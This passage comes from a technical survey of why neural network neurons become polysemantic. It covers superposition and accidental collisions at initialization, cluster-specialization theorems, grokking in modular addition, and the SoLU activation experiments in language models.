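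A large enough difference in importance outweighs the effect of sparsity. With six features and three neurons, a feature at least 2.5 times as important as each of the other five gets a full dimension at any kurtosis. Experiments with other activation functions gave broadly similar results.

However, a feature with a full dimension to itself doesn't necessarily have its own neuron, because capacity doesn't depend on how the features are rotated relative to the neuron axes. Rotation can therefore still make neurons polysemantic, a cause that Scherlis and colleagues set aside. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists rotation as a cause, along with nonlinear representations of features and representations that combine parts without having separate features.

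### Collisions at initialization

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, argue that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are more than enough for every feature. Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, works through the mechanism in a toy network with n features and at least as many neurons, m. Each training input contains exactly one feature, with a value of 1. The vector Wᵢ lists feature i's weights to the m neurons, and the network's output is ReLU(WWᵀx). The loss includes an L1 penalty, which charges λ times the sum of the absolute activations. Leaving out constant factors, each feature's weights change during training at the rate

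(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)Wᵢ − Σⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)Wⱼ − λ·sign(Wᵢ)

where the sum covers all the other features. The first term stretches the vector towards a length of 1. The second pushes apart features that point in similar directions, and the third shrinks every weight by the same amount.

At initialization, every feature has small random weights to all the neurons. The first term increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty subtracts a fixed amount, so large weights grow and small ones shrink. For example, if λ is 0.01 and ‖Wᵢ‖² is 0.9, a weight of 0.3 grows at a rate of 0.02, while a weight of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.005. The threshold between growing and shrinking is λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²), which is 0.1 here. It rises as the vector approaches its full length, which eliminates more weights. The number left falls roughly as 1/(λt)², where t is training time, until only one remains, most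 likely the one that was largest at the start.

Two features sometimes have their largest weights on the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, each feature activates the other's output, and the second term removes one or both from the neuron. If the signs are opposite, Wᵢ·Wⱼ is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. The neuron then has a positive activation for one feature and a negative one for the other. Because the two features never occur together, the network still reconstructs every input correctly, so further training does not push them apart.

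With n features and m neurons, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1/m chance of colliding on the same neuron. For 100 features and 10,000 neurons, the expected number of collisions is 4,950/10,000, or about 0.5, and the chance of at least one in any given initialization is about 39%. Only half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the report's formula for the expected number of polysemantic neurons is roughly n²/(4m), or 0.25 here.

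Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the number of polysemantic neurons followed the formula fairly closely. The formula gives 64 for the narrowest network, a quarter of its neurons, and 4 for the widest. Polysemantic neurons become rare only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) finds the same quadratic relationship in a theoretical analysis of sparse autoencoders. With n features and at least n² neurons, each feature almost certainly starts out with a neuron that is aligned with it and only weakly aligned with the others.

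The mechanism requires something that concentrates each feature on one neuron. In the toy network, this is the L1 penalty, which is uncommon in practice. Without it, the network would have no special axes, and counting the features on each neuron would make little sense. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* identifies noise in the neurons as another possible cause of this concentration. Bricken (2023) similarly argues that coping with noise is a key driver of sparse activations, even without an L1 penalty. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that ordinary activation functions or layer normalization might also concentrate features, but they don't test either in their preliminary report.

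The training data may matter even more. One reader of the preliminary report objected that its features never occur together in an input, so sharing a neuron does no harm. If two features with opposite signs on one neuron appeared in the same input, they would partly cancel out, as in the example with 0.8 and 0.5, and training would tend to separate them. The reader predicted that polysemanticity would then fall sharply, perhaps to zero if features co-occurred often enough. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that someone should measure the effect.

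### Telling the two explanations apart

The two accounts differ in what they predict:

| | Superposition | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Width | The need to share ends once there are as many neurons as useful features | Some sharing remains until neurons number about the square of the features |
| Sparsity | Sparser features share more | Features that rarely occur together can stay on one neuron at no cost |
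| Initialization | Importance, sparsity and correlations largely determine which features share | Chance determines which features share, so it varies between random seeds |
| Training time | Training moves towards sharing because it lowers the loss | The overlap exists at step 0, and training strengthens it |

Sparsity is a poor test because both accounts predict more sharing among rare features. Width would be a better test if we knew how many useful features a language model could represent. Each of Pythia-70M's layers has 2,048 neurons. If a layer has only 1,000 useful features to represent, superposition is unnecessary and any sharing should be accidental, but if it has a million, the layer is far too narrow to give each feature its own neuron.

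Inspecting a neuron after training may not reveal why it is polysemantic either. An accidental collision leaves two features with opposite signs on one neuron, just like the (1, −1) pair that superposition produces. Recovering more features from a layer's activations than the layer has neurons is stronger evidence for superposition, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). Even then, some of the layer's neurons could be polysemantic by accident.

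If chance alone decided which features share a neuron, models trained from different random seeds would rarely have the same pairings. In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, the data strongly influenced which features interfered. Correlated features tended to get perpendicular directions, while features that never occurred together tended to interfere. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong and colleagues (2026) report that patterns of interference transfer between language models, which they interpret as a sign of shared internal organization. This is hard to explain if all interference comes from random initialization, though some pairings in every model could still be accidental.

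Results on co-occurrence are mixed. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that units in sparse autoencoders become polysemantic because features often occur together, whether or not they are correlated. The reader's objection to Lecomte and colleagues implies the opposite for their network. The difference may come from the signs with which features share a unit. Two features that usually appear together can share a unit if they have the same sign, but they cancel out if their signs are opposite. The autoencoder result also concerns networks trained to reconstruct activations under a limit on how much information they use, so it may not apply to MLP neurons.

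Some neurons that look polysemantic may need neither explanation. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), a study of individual MLP neurons, points out that a neuron can seem to respond to several concepts because the texts that activate it share a word. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about money and in texts about rivers might only detect the word. Counting that neuron as evidence of superposition would overstate how many unrelated features the layer packs together.

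Checkpoints offer a more direct test of the accident account. If a neuron became polysemantic by accident, the features it ends up responding to should already have had unusually large weights on it at step 0. This is easy to check in a toy network, where the features are fixed inputs. It is harder to check in a transformer because the earlier layers are also untrained at step 0, so a direction that later represents German text, for example, may not represent anything yet.

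Another approach is to separate the features that share a neuron and measure the change in loss. If the layer is short of neurons, separating some features means dropping others, and the loss should rise. If the sharing is accidental, spare neurons can take over one of the features without raising the loss. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* calls for measurements of this trade-off, and experiments with the SoLU activation function provide some evidence of it in language models. The preliminary report also suggests copying a polysemantic neuron, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their input weights and training further. Even if each copy then specialized in one feature, the result would be ambiguous, because the extra neuron also adds capacity to the layer.

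## Small networks in which neurons specialize

In some small networks, training reliably turns neurons with random weights into ones that each handle one part of the data, although the loss doesn't reward this directly. The tasks are simple enough that researchers can write down the right answer in advance, prove how some of these neurons form, and test which training choices produce more of them.

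### A task made of clusters

Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on data that fall into clusters. In their first experiment, each input is a list of 60 numbers and belongs to one of 25 clusters. The first 25 numbers identify the cluster: an input from cluster 3 has a value near 1 in position 3 and values near 0 in the other 24. The remaining 35 numbers are random draws from a standard normal distribution. For an input from cluster c, the network has to predict

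y = g_c(x₂₅₊c) + noise

where g_c is a quadratic, a cubic, a sine or a hyperbolic tangent, depending on the cluster. The network therefore needs the number in position 28 for cluster 3 and the number in position 29 for cluster 4. It trains on 500,000 inputs and their targets, but never receives the cluster labels.

The specialization score measures whether a neuron's input weights concentrate on one cluster. For an input vector w and a cluster c, it is

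S = √((w·μ_c)² + (w·v_c)²) / ‖w‖

Here μ_c is the direction of the cluster's mean (position c) and v_c is the direction that predicts the target (position 25 + c). The neuron's score is its highest value over all clusters, and a neuron that scores at least 0.9 counts as specialized. At a score of 0.9, 81% of the squared length of w lies in the plane of the two directions. For a gated neuron, both input vectors must reach 0.9 for the same cluster.

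The monosemanticity score uses activations instead of weights:

M = (mean squared activation on the neuron's own cluster) / (sum of the mean squared activations on every cluster)

A neuron that is equally active on all 25 clusters scores 0.04. The researchers calculated M only for specialized neurons and counted how many scored above 0.5. This threshold is fairly demanding. A neuron whose mean squared activation is 30 times higher on its own cluster than on each of the other 24 (3 versus 0.1) scores only 3/5.4, or 0.56.

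Two hypothetical ReLU neurons for cluster 3 show why both scores are necessary. The first computes ReLU(x₂₈). Its weights lie entirely in the cluster's plane, so S is 1, but x₂₈ has the same distribution in every cluster, so M is 0.04. The second computes ReLU(5x₃ + x₂₈ − 4). Its S is also 1, but the input to its ReLU averages 1 on cluster 3 and −4 on every other cluster, so M is above 0.99. The large weight on the cluster's mean and the negative bias make it selective.

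### How a random neuron settles on one cluster

Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that neurons specialize early in training on a simplified version of the task. The data have K clusters in 2K dimensions, and the target in every cluster is the same cubic function, (t³ − 3t)/√6. All coordinates have noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the clusters overlap heavily. The network has ReLU neurons without biases. Its input weights start random and tiny, and its output weights start at zero. Training follows the exact gradient for unlimited data in infinitely small steps.

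The theorem holds for almost every random start and any tolerance δ between 0 and 1. If the initial weights are small enough, there is a time at which every neuron has a specialization score of at least √(1 − δ²). With δ = 0.43, for example, this minimum is just over 0.9.

The proof begins with the zero output weights. Since the network outputs zero, its error is the target itself, and each neuron at first learns almost independently of the others. Its direction changes according to

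C(ω) = average of y × ReLU(ω·x)

where ω is the neuron's input vector scaled to length 1. If C is positive at the start, the output weight becomes positive and the gradient turns ω towards directions with a higher C. If C is negative, the output weight becomes negative and the gradient makes C more negative. In both cases, the neuron's output becomes more strongly correlated with the target.

For these data, the average works out as

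C(ω) = −(1/(K√6)) × Σ b_c φ(b_c) ρ_c³

where b_c and ρ_c are the components of ω along μ_c and v_c, and φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The squares of all these components add up to 1, so a neuron can only gain weight on one cluster by losing it elsewhere.

Because the components are cubed, dividing a neuron's weight between clusters gives a smaller total than concentrating it on one. Suppose a neuron has equal components along the means of two clusters, and its squared components along their predictive directions are both 0.4. The cubes of the two predictive components then add up to 0.506. Shifting the squares to 0.5 and 0.3 raises the total to 0.518, so a slight imbalance between the clusters grows. The researchers prove that every balance between two or more clusters is unstable, and that training from a random start ends at such a balance with probability zero.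 In the accident account of polysemanticity, by contrast, a neuron that serves two features can be stable.

Each stable direction involves a single cluster. Its components are about 0.89 along the cluster's predictive direction and 0.46 along the cluster's mean, and each can be positive or negative. A neuron's starting direction alone determines which cluster it ends up with.

Since the clusters are interchangeable and the starting directions are random, each neuron is equally likely to end up with any cluster. The chance that m neurons all miss a particular cluster is (1 − 1/K)^m, which is less than e^(−m/K). The chance that at least one cluster gets no neuron is therefore less than K·e^(−m/K). To keep this below η, a network needs

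m ≥ K ln(K/η)

neurons. For 25 clusters and a 99% chance of covering them all, the bound is 25 × ln(2,500), or about 196 neurons. With only 25 neurons, an average of nine clusters would have none. Fifty clusters would need about 426 neurons for the same 99%.

The theorem covers the alignment of weights, not monosemanticity, and the two can differ greatly in the stable directions. On inputs from other clusters, a neuron with weights in a stable direction receives an input that averages zero, and it is active half the time. Because the formula is symmetric, about half of the neurons point away from their own cluster's mean, so they are less active on that cluster than on the rest. With 25 clusters, M is about 0.08 for a neuron that points towards the mean and 0.02 for one that points away, although S is 1 for both. In the experiments, neurons have biases and the numbers that identify the cluster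 have much less noise, so the neurons can be more selective.

The proof also covers only early training, while the network's output is still close to zero. Later, the neurons influence one another, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they stay specialized. The network has no attention layer or residual stream. Each input belongs to exactly one cluster, whereas a token in a language model can have many features at once, such as being German, part of a legal text and the start of a sentence.

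### What specialization is good for

In the clustered task, no small set of directions predicts the target for every input. Abedsoltan and colleagues compared their networks with the Recursive Feature Machine, a method that learns one set of important directions for the whole dataset. It did about as well as the networks when the data had one or two clusters, but fell behind with 10 or 50.

The networks also learned the clusters in the data without being given cluster labels. In a separate experiment, the researchers grouped inputs by which neurons contributed to the output, specifying only the number of groups. They then fitted a separate Recursive Feature Machine to each group. This was nearly as accurate as fitting one to each true cluster.

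A second theorem makes the advantage precise for data in which the first K numbers identify the cluster without noise. As the number of clusters grows, a network of this kind can bring its error towards zero using a number of examples that grows as a power of K, but the Recursive Feature Machine can't do this for any power. The theorem assumes that training finds the best network within a limit on the size of the weights, and doesn't show that gradient descent would find it.

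The proof builds its network from pairs of specialized neurons such as

ReLU(x₂₈ − t·x₃) − ReLU(x₂₈ − (t + 1)·x₃)

On cluster 3, where x₃ is 1, the pair produces a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 as x₂₈ goes from t to t + 1. On every other cluster, x₃ is 0, so the two neurons have equal activations and cancel out, although both are often active there. A network can therefore keep its clusters separate without monosemantic neurons.

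### Comparing activation functions

Abedsoltan and colleagues ran the experiments with ReLU, GELU, SwiGLU and ReGLU, which is SwiGLU with ReLU in place of Swish. They used two more datasets with 50 clusters in 40 dimensions, where the directions of different clusters overlap. The target depends on one direction per cluster in one dataset and on three in the other.

The scores cover only "active" neurons, the smallest group that accounts for 99.9% of the total importance in a network. Importance is the size of a neuron's input weights multiplied by the size of its output weight. The figures below are averages over three training runs, and the last column gives an approximate number of neurons, calculated by multiplying those averages.

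| Data | Function | Active neurons | Specialized (% of active) | Mean M of specialized | M above 0.5 (% of specialized) | Number with M above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 clusters | ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7 | 0.65 | 65.7 | 400 |
| | GELU | 431 | 77.7 | 0.44 | 45.7 | 150 |
| | ReGLU | 406 | 44.3 | 0.95 | 95.6 | 170 |
| | SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7 | 0.67 | 71.8 | 100 |
| 50 clusters, one direction | ReLU | 3,332 | 22.2 | 0.97 | 99.5 | 740 |
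| | GELU | 502 | 74.6 | 0.66 | 65.4 | 240 |
| | ReGLU | 399 | 75.3 | 0.99 | 99.2 | 300 |
| | SwiGLU | 692 | 39.9 | 0.66 | 68.9 | 190 |
| 50 clusters, three directions | ReLU | 3,378 | 24.3 | 0.98 | 99.8 | 820 |
| | GELU | 1,068 | 70.6 | 0.72 | 79.8 | 600 |
| | ReGLU | 387 | 95.2 | 1.00 | 100.0 | 370 |
| | SwiGLU | 483 | 63.1 | 0.59 | 56.7 | 170 |

Chance doesn't explain the specialization. When the researchers pointed the active neurons' weights in random directions, 5,000 times per network, almost none reached 0.9.

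The ranking of the activation functions depends on the measure. ReLU has the lowest percentage of specialized neurons on all three datasets but the highest number, because it has many more active neurons. GELU has the highest percentage on the first dataset and ReGLU on the third, and they are nearly tied on the second. ReGLU has the highest mean M on all three datasets. GELU has the lowest on the first and SwiGLU on the other two, though only by a small margin on the second.

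The results also depend on the threshold. If the required specialization score is lowered to 0.7, SwiGLU rises from 63% to 87% on the third dataset, above GELU's 85%. The test is also stricter for gated neurons, because both of their input vectors have to pass.

ReLU and ReGLU, the two functions that output exactly zero when the ReLU's input is negative, have high monosemanticity scores on the 50-cluster data. This is possibly because GELU and Swish give small outputs for negative inputs, which contribute to M on every cluster. GELU's minimum output, about −0.17, adds 0.029 to the mean squared activation. Over 49 other clusters, that could add as much as 1.4, enough to lower M considerably for a neuron that is otherwise active only on its own cluster.

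More monosemantic neurons didn't mean better predictions. SwiGLU had the lowest error on the first two datasets, with a mean squared error of 0.005 on the first, compared with 0.012 for ReGLU, 0.023 for GELU and 0.054 for ReLU. The comparison isn't quite fair, because every network had 4,096 neurons, which gave the gated networks nearly twice as many weights.

All of these networks also had at least 80 neurons for every cluster. Superposition predicts the most sharing when neurons are scarce, and the experiments don't cover that case. They show that neurons can specialize under any of the four functions when neurons are plentiful, but not which function would give a language model the most interpretable neurons.

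### Training choices that favour monosemantic neurons

Networks trained with the same data, architecture and loss can end up with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) showed this with 512 artificial features, each present in an input with probability 1/64. A fixed random matrix compresses the features into 64 numbers, and a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons is trained to recover the original 512.

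To score a neuron, they presented each feature alone at full strength and divided the neuron's largest activation by the sum of its positive activations. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if this score was above 0.999, which is far stricter than requiring an M above 0.5. A neuron with an activation of 1 for one feature and 0.01 for another would score 0.990 and fail.

Networks trained at different learning rates reached practically the same loss, but higher learning rates produced many more monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The remaining four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. Networks trained at low rates had many neurons that responded to most of the features. Every network had twice as many neurons as features, so a shortage of neurons can't explain why these neurons responded to so many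 features.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias helps because squeezing 512 features into 64 numbers makes absent features look weakly present. The bias keeps a neuron inactive unless the signal is strong enough that its feature is probably present.

Jermyn and colleagues then used this pattern to steer training. They started every bias near −1, low enough that no neuron was active. An inactive ReLU neuron gets no gradient, so they added weight decay to the biases, which slowly moved them towards zero until neurons began to activate and learn. They switched the decay off for the second half of training. Networks trained this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with a loss comparable to ordinary training. The starting value hardly mattered as long as it was below about −0.125 (the negative square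 root of the feature frequency).

Each of these networks still had 65 neurons with positive biases, one more than the 64 compressed inputs. With 32 inputs there were 33 such neurons, and with 128 there were 130. These neurons are polysemantic, but together they compute an almost linear function that raises every output slightly, in proportion to the strength of its feature.

The number of monosemantic neurons could also keep rising after the loss levelled off, most clearly when some features were much rarer than others. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the network was still learning the rarest features, which barely affect the average loss. If the same happens in language models, a flat loss curve doesn't mean that interpretable neurons have stopped forming.

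The method has limits even in toy networks. When the task was to output absolute values, training needed a high learning rate or slower decay in addition to a negative starting bias. Monosemantic neurons nearly disappeared when an average input contained about twice as many features as there were compressed inputs. The method also worked for GELU, but only with a starting bias close to −1. Experiments with SoLU gave no clear results.

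The learning rate also complicates the comparison of activation functions by Abedsoltan and colleagues, who chose the rate separately for each function based on its error on held-out data. All four functions used the same rate on the first dataset, but on the two datasets with 50 clusters, the rate for ReLU and GELU was about three times the rate for the gated functions. Some of the differences between functions on those two datasets may come from the learning rate.

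### Neurons in a transformer that adds numbers

In the experiments above, the researchers chose the features. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) describes a small transformer whose neurons learned to compute functions that nobody had specified. The model has one layer with 512 ReLU neurons and learns to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. It is trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

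The model solves the task by treating numbers as angles. If the numbers 0 to 112 lie evenly around a circle, 100 is at about 318.6 degrees and 20 is at 63.7. The two angles add up to 382.3 degrees, which is the same as 22.3, the position of 7. The model represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them with identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

The frequency w = 2πk/113 sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. For each possible answer c, the model calculates a logit from cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest for the correct c.

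A single frequency barely separates some wrong answers from the correct one. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, while the correct answer gets 1. With k = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.990, so adding the two waves gives it a much lower total than the correct answer. The model uses five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Most neurons work with only one of these frequencies. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. The output weights followed the same grouping. For example, the 44 neurons for k = 14 affected the logits almost entirely through waves of that frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of all 433 neurons with the values from the formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy didn't change.

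These neurons are interpretable in a different sense from a German neuron. A person who read the number pairs that most strongly activate one of them would probably see no pattern and call the neuron polysemantic. The pattern appears only after a Fourier transform, which splits the activations into waves. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that this tool is specific to modular addition, so it is not a general way to find hidden functions in a language model's neurons.

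The model also shows grokking, meaning that it predicts its training pairs almost perfectly early on, but its accuracy on new pairs jumps only much later. To see what happens in between, Nanda and colleagues used two measures. Restricted loss is the model's loss when only the five final frequencies are kept in the logits. Excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed.

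During the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), training loss and excluded loss both fell while restricted loss stayed high, so the model was memorizing pairs without using the five frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the model gradually came to rely on the frequencies, although its loss on new pairs was still high. That loss dropped suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorized solution that had been interfering with the general one.

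Both measures describe the network as a whole, so they don't show when a given neuron settled on its frequency. They also track frequencies chosen from the finished model, so they could miss others that the model used earlier and then dropped. In 2024, *Clustering and Alignment* still called it an open problem to explain in detail how training produces such algorithms. It also notes that transformers can solve modular addition with either of two algorithms.

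Four more runs with other random seeds went through the same three phases. Memorization ended at around epoch 1,400 in all of them, but the later phases came at different times. The models ended up with three or four frequencies, which differed from run to run. The starting weights may help determine which functions the neurons learn, as they do in the theorem for clusters, but the experiment didn't test this separately.

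The long delay depends on the training set-up. Without weight decay or another form of regularization, the model never generalized. With enough training pairs, training and test loss fell sharply together. Language models usually train on far more text than they could memorize, so their neurons may form without separate phases of memorization and cleanup.

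## Language models trained with the SoLU activation function

In toy networks, changes to training can greatly increase the number of monosemantic neurons while hardly affecting the loss. *Softmax Linear Units*, published by Anthropic in June 2022, tested whether a design change could do the same in language models with up to 50 billion parameters. Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of transformers that differed only in how their MLP layers computed activations, then rated neurons from both models in each pair without knowing which model a neuron came from.

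### How SoLU favours single neurons

GELU is close to x × sigmoid(1.7x), where the sigmoid function turns a neuron's input into a number between 0 and 1. SoLU, short for softmax linear unit, replaces the sigmoid with a softmax over the whole layer, which gives each neuron a share of a total of 1:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

Here x is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons, and the multiplication is entry by entry. With ReLU or GELU, a neuron's activation depends only on its own input. With SoLU, it also depends on the inputs to every other neuron in the layer. The following examples use a layer of four neurons:

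| Inputs | Softmax shares | SoLU activations |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (0.48, 0.02, 0.48, 0.02) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

For (4, 1, 4, 1), the two large inputs get nearly all the softmax weight, so SoLU roughly halves them but divides the small inputs by 42. For (4, 0, 0, 0), the single large input keeps 95% of its value, while each neuron in (1, 1, 1, 1) keeps only a quarter. The contrast remains when the vectors have equal length. The vector (2, 2, 2, 2) is as long as (4, 0, 0, 0), but SoLU shrinks its length from 4 to 1. A feature therefore has a much larger effect if it is aligned with one neuron than if it is spread over several.

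Competition between neurons is stronger in a layer of realistic width. Suppose a layer has 2,048 neurons and all but one have an input of zero. If the remaining neuron's input is 4, its activation is only 0.10, because the other 2,047 neurons account for most of the softmax denominator. If its input is 8, its activation is 4.74, so doubling the input multiplies the activation by about 46. If a second neuron then receives an input of 10, the first neuron's activation drops from 4.74 to 0.88, although its own input is still 8.

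### The cost of SoLU and the LayerNorm that removed it

In preliminary experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more performance.

Such a cost fits a shortage of neurons better than accidental sharing. Elhage and colleagues regard the cost as circumstantial evidence for superposition.

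They removed the cost by adding a LayerNorm, short for layer normalization, after the SoLU. For a list of activations a, it computes

LN(a) = γ × (a − mean(a)) / std(a) + β

where γ and β are learned weights and std is the standard deviation. With this addition, SoLU models of every size performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger. The losses mostly differed by no more than 0.01, compared with total losses of 1.6 to 3. The SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse on a set of trivia questions, but on most of the tests the scores were similar. The softmax slowed training by less than 1%.

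However, LayerNorm also undoes part of what SoLU does. Writing S for the softmax denominator, each neuron's activation is xe^x/S. Because S is the same number for every neuron in the layer, it divides the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor as the activations, and it cancels out:

LN(xe^x/S) = LN(xe^x)

The cancellation is exact except for a tiny constant that software usually adds to avoid division by zero. The rest of the model therefore receives the same values as if the activation function were xe^x, which acts on each neuron separately. This function still favours large inputs, turning 4 into 218 and 1 into 2.7. But the layer no longer penalizes a vector for being spread over many neurons, as an example with γ = 1 and β = 0 shows:

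| Inputs | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

The concentrated vector is about seven times as long as the spread-out one after SoLU, but both have a length of 2 after LayerNorm. LayerNorm can therefore return a feature that SoLU has almost erased to full strength, as long as no neuron in the layer has a large activation on the same token.

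Elhage and colleagues now believe this is at least part of why LayerNorm restored performance. They originally added it because they thought it might correct the scale of the activations and make the model easier to train. Both explanations could be true, and the comparison doesn't separate them. If SoLU alone performed badly partly because its outputs were at the wrong scale, the 30–50% penalty overstates how much the models needed superposition.

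### Rating the neurons

The ratings covered five model sizes, with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. For each size, Elhage and colleagues drew 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary one. They also included 60 neurons from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU.

Three of the paper's authors rated the neurons. For each neuron, a rater typically saw 20 passages, each a few paragraphs long, with shades of red marking the tokens that activated the neuron. The rater spent one to two minutes looking for a pattern. The neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The raters saw neurons from the different models in random order and without labels.

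In the models with up to 40 layers, the raters judged about 35% of neurons interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. In the 64-layer models, the shares were 33% and 42%. The share for the model with LayerNorm alone was about halfway between those for the ordinary and SoLU 16-layer models.

With only 60 neurons per model, chance has a large effect on these percentages. The standard error of the difference between two shares is

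√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

For the 64-layer models, 33% and 42% of 60 neurons are 20 and 25 neurons. The difference is 8.3 percentage points and its standard error is 8.8. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the difference:

| Comparison | Neurons per group | Shares | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and SoLU, one size up to 40 layers | 60 | 35% and 60% | 25 | 8 to 42 |
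| Ordinary and SoLU, four sizes up to 40 layers together | 240 | 35% and 60% | 25 | 16 to 34 |
| Ordinary and SoLU, 64 layers | 60 | 33% and 42% | 8 | −9 to 26 |
| Ordinary and LayerNorm alone, 16 layers | 60 | 35% and about 47% | 12 | −5 to 30 |

The gain in the smaller models is far too large to be due to the choice of neurons. At 64 layers, the data are consistent with no gain, but also with a gain as large as in the smaller models. The estimated gain there is about 17 points lower than in the four smaller sizes, with an interval for the difference from −3 to 36. The LayerNorm model can't be reliably distinguished from either of the models it was compared with.

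Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater is less likely to recognise in two minutes. They also raise the possibility that something about training very deep models weakens SoLU's effect.

The intervals account for the choice of neurons but not for differences between raters. One rater judged about 20% of ordinary neurons interpretable and the other two about 40%, while all three judged about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable. The stricter rater was less willing to ignore weak activations. Blinding may also have been imperfect, since SoLU shrinks weak activations and a rater might have recognised the resulting pattern of highlights.

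Some of SoLU's 25-point gain may also come from which activations the raters saw rather than from what the neurons learned. The raters saw activations from before the LayerNorm, which include the softmax denominator. That denominator has practically no effect on the model's output, but it changes from token to token, so it affects which passages rank highest. The same trained model could get a different rating if the raters saw xe^x instead.

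### What neurons respond to at different depths

Besides rating neurons, Elhage and colleagues explored the SoLU models informally and found that neurons at different depths tend to do different things. They started with a one-layer model, where a neuron's output weights show nearly all of its effect on the predictions. One neuron in this model activates on base64 text. Its vocabulary projection promotes mixed-case letter fragments, which are typical of base64, and suppresses common English words.

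In larger models, many neurons in the early layers combine tokens into meaningful units, a process the paper calls "de-tokenization". One neuron activates on the token "ing" when it follows the token "Trend" to form "Trending". Others distinguish uses of the same token. For example, three neurons respond to the word "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none responds to the English verb. SoLU seemed to help most in these early layers, where the researchers had made almost no progress with ordinary models despite considerable effort.

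Neurons in the middle layers often represent more abstract properties. One activates only on numbers used to count people, whether written as digits or words. This neuron has to use the surrounding text, because the number alone doesn't indicate what is being counted.

Neurons in the late layers often turn words back into tokens. For example, one activates on "st" and promotes "rag" as the next token, which helps the model write "stragglers". Another activates on "n" and promotes "app", which helps it write "nappies". These neurons work like extra vocabulary items that are available only when the preceding tokens fit.

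The researchers also noticed that a neuron in a small model sometimes seemed to split into several in a larger one. For example, a neuron for hexadecimal numbers in one model corresponded to separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters in another. The researchers chose their examples by exploration rather than by sampling, so these don't show how common each type of neuron is. They also didn't systematically compare the SoLU models with ordinary ones, so the types may not be specific to SoLU.

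Foote and colleagues later measured the difference between layers more systematically by applying Neuron to Graph, their program for predicting activations from token patterns, to all 18,432 neurons of a six-layer SoLU model. The average F1 score fell with every layer, from 0.68 in the first to 0.37 in the last. The score of a simpler method, which only recorded which tokens had activated a neuron before, fell from 0.53 to 0.27. Activations in later layers also depended on more of the preceding text. One neuron in the fifth layer, for example, responded to text that began with "category: reptiles" and later contained "idae", an ending found in the scientific names of animal families.

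This agrees with the description of early neurons as concrete and later ones as more abstract. It doesn't mean that later neurons are less interpretable in general, because the program matches exact tokens. A neuron that responds to numbers of people could be clear to a person and still score poorly, since many different sentences mention a number of people.

Ordinary models also provide indirect evidence that early layers do similar work in models of different sizes. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) compared Pythia models and found that early layers had similar representations in models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. They suggest de-tokenization as a plausible reason. Their measure compares whole layers, so it can't show that the models contain the same neurons.

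### Features hidden in small activations

The main objection to SoLU is that it may make some features easier to find while hiding others. This is possible because LayerNorm can amplify patterns of small activations, which people miss if they look only at the strongest activations.

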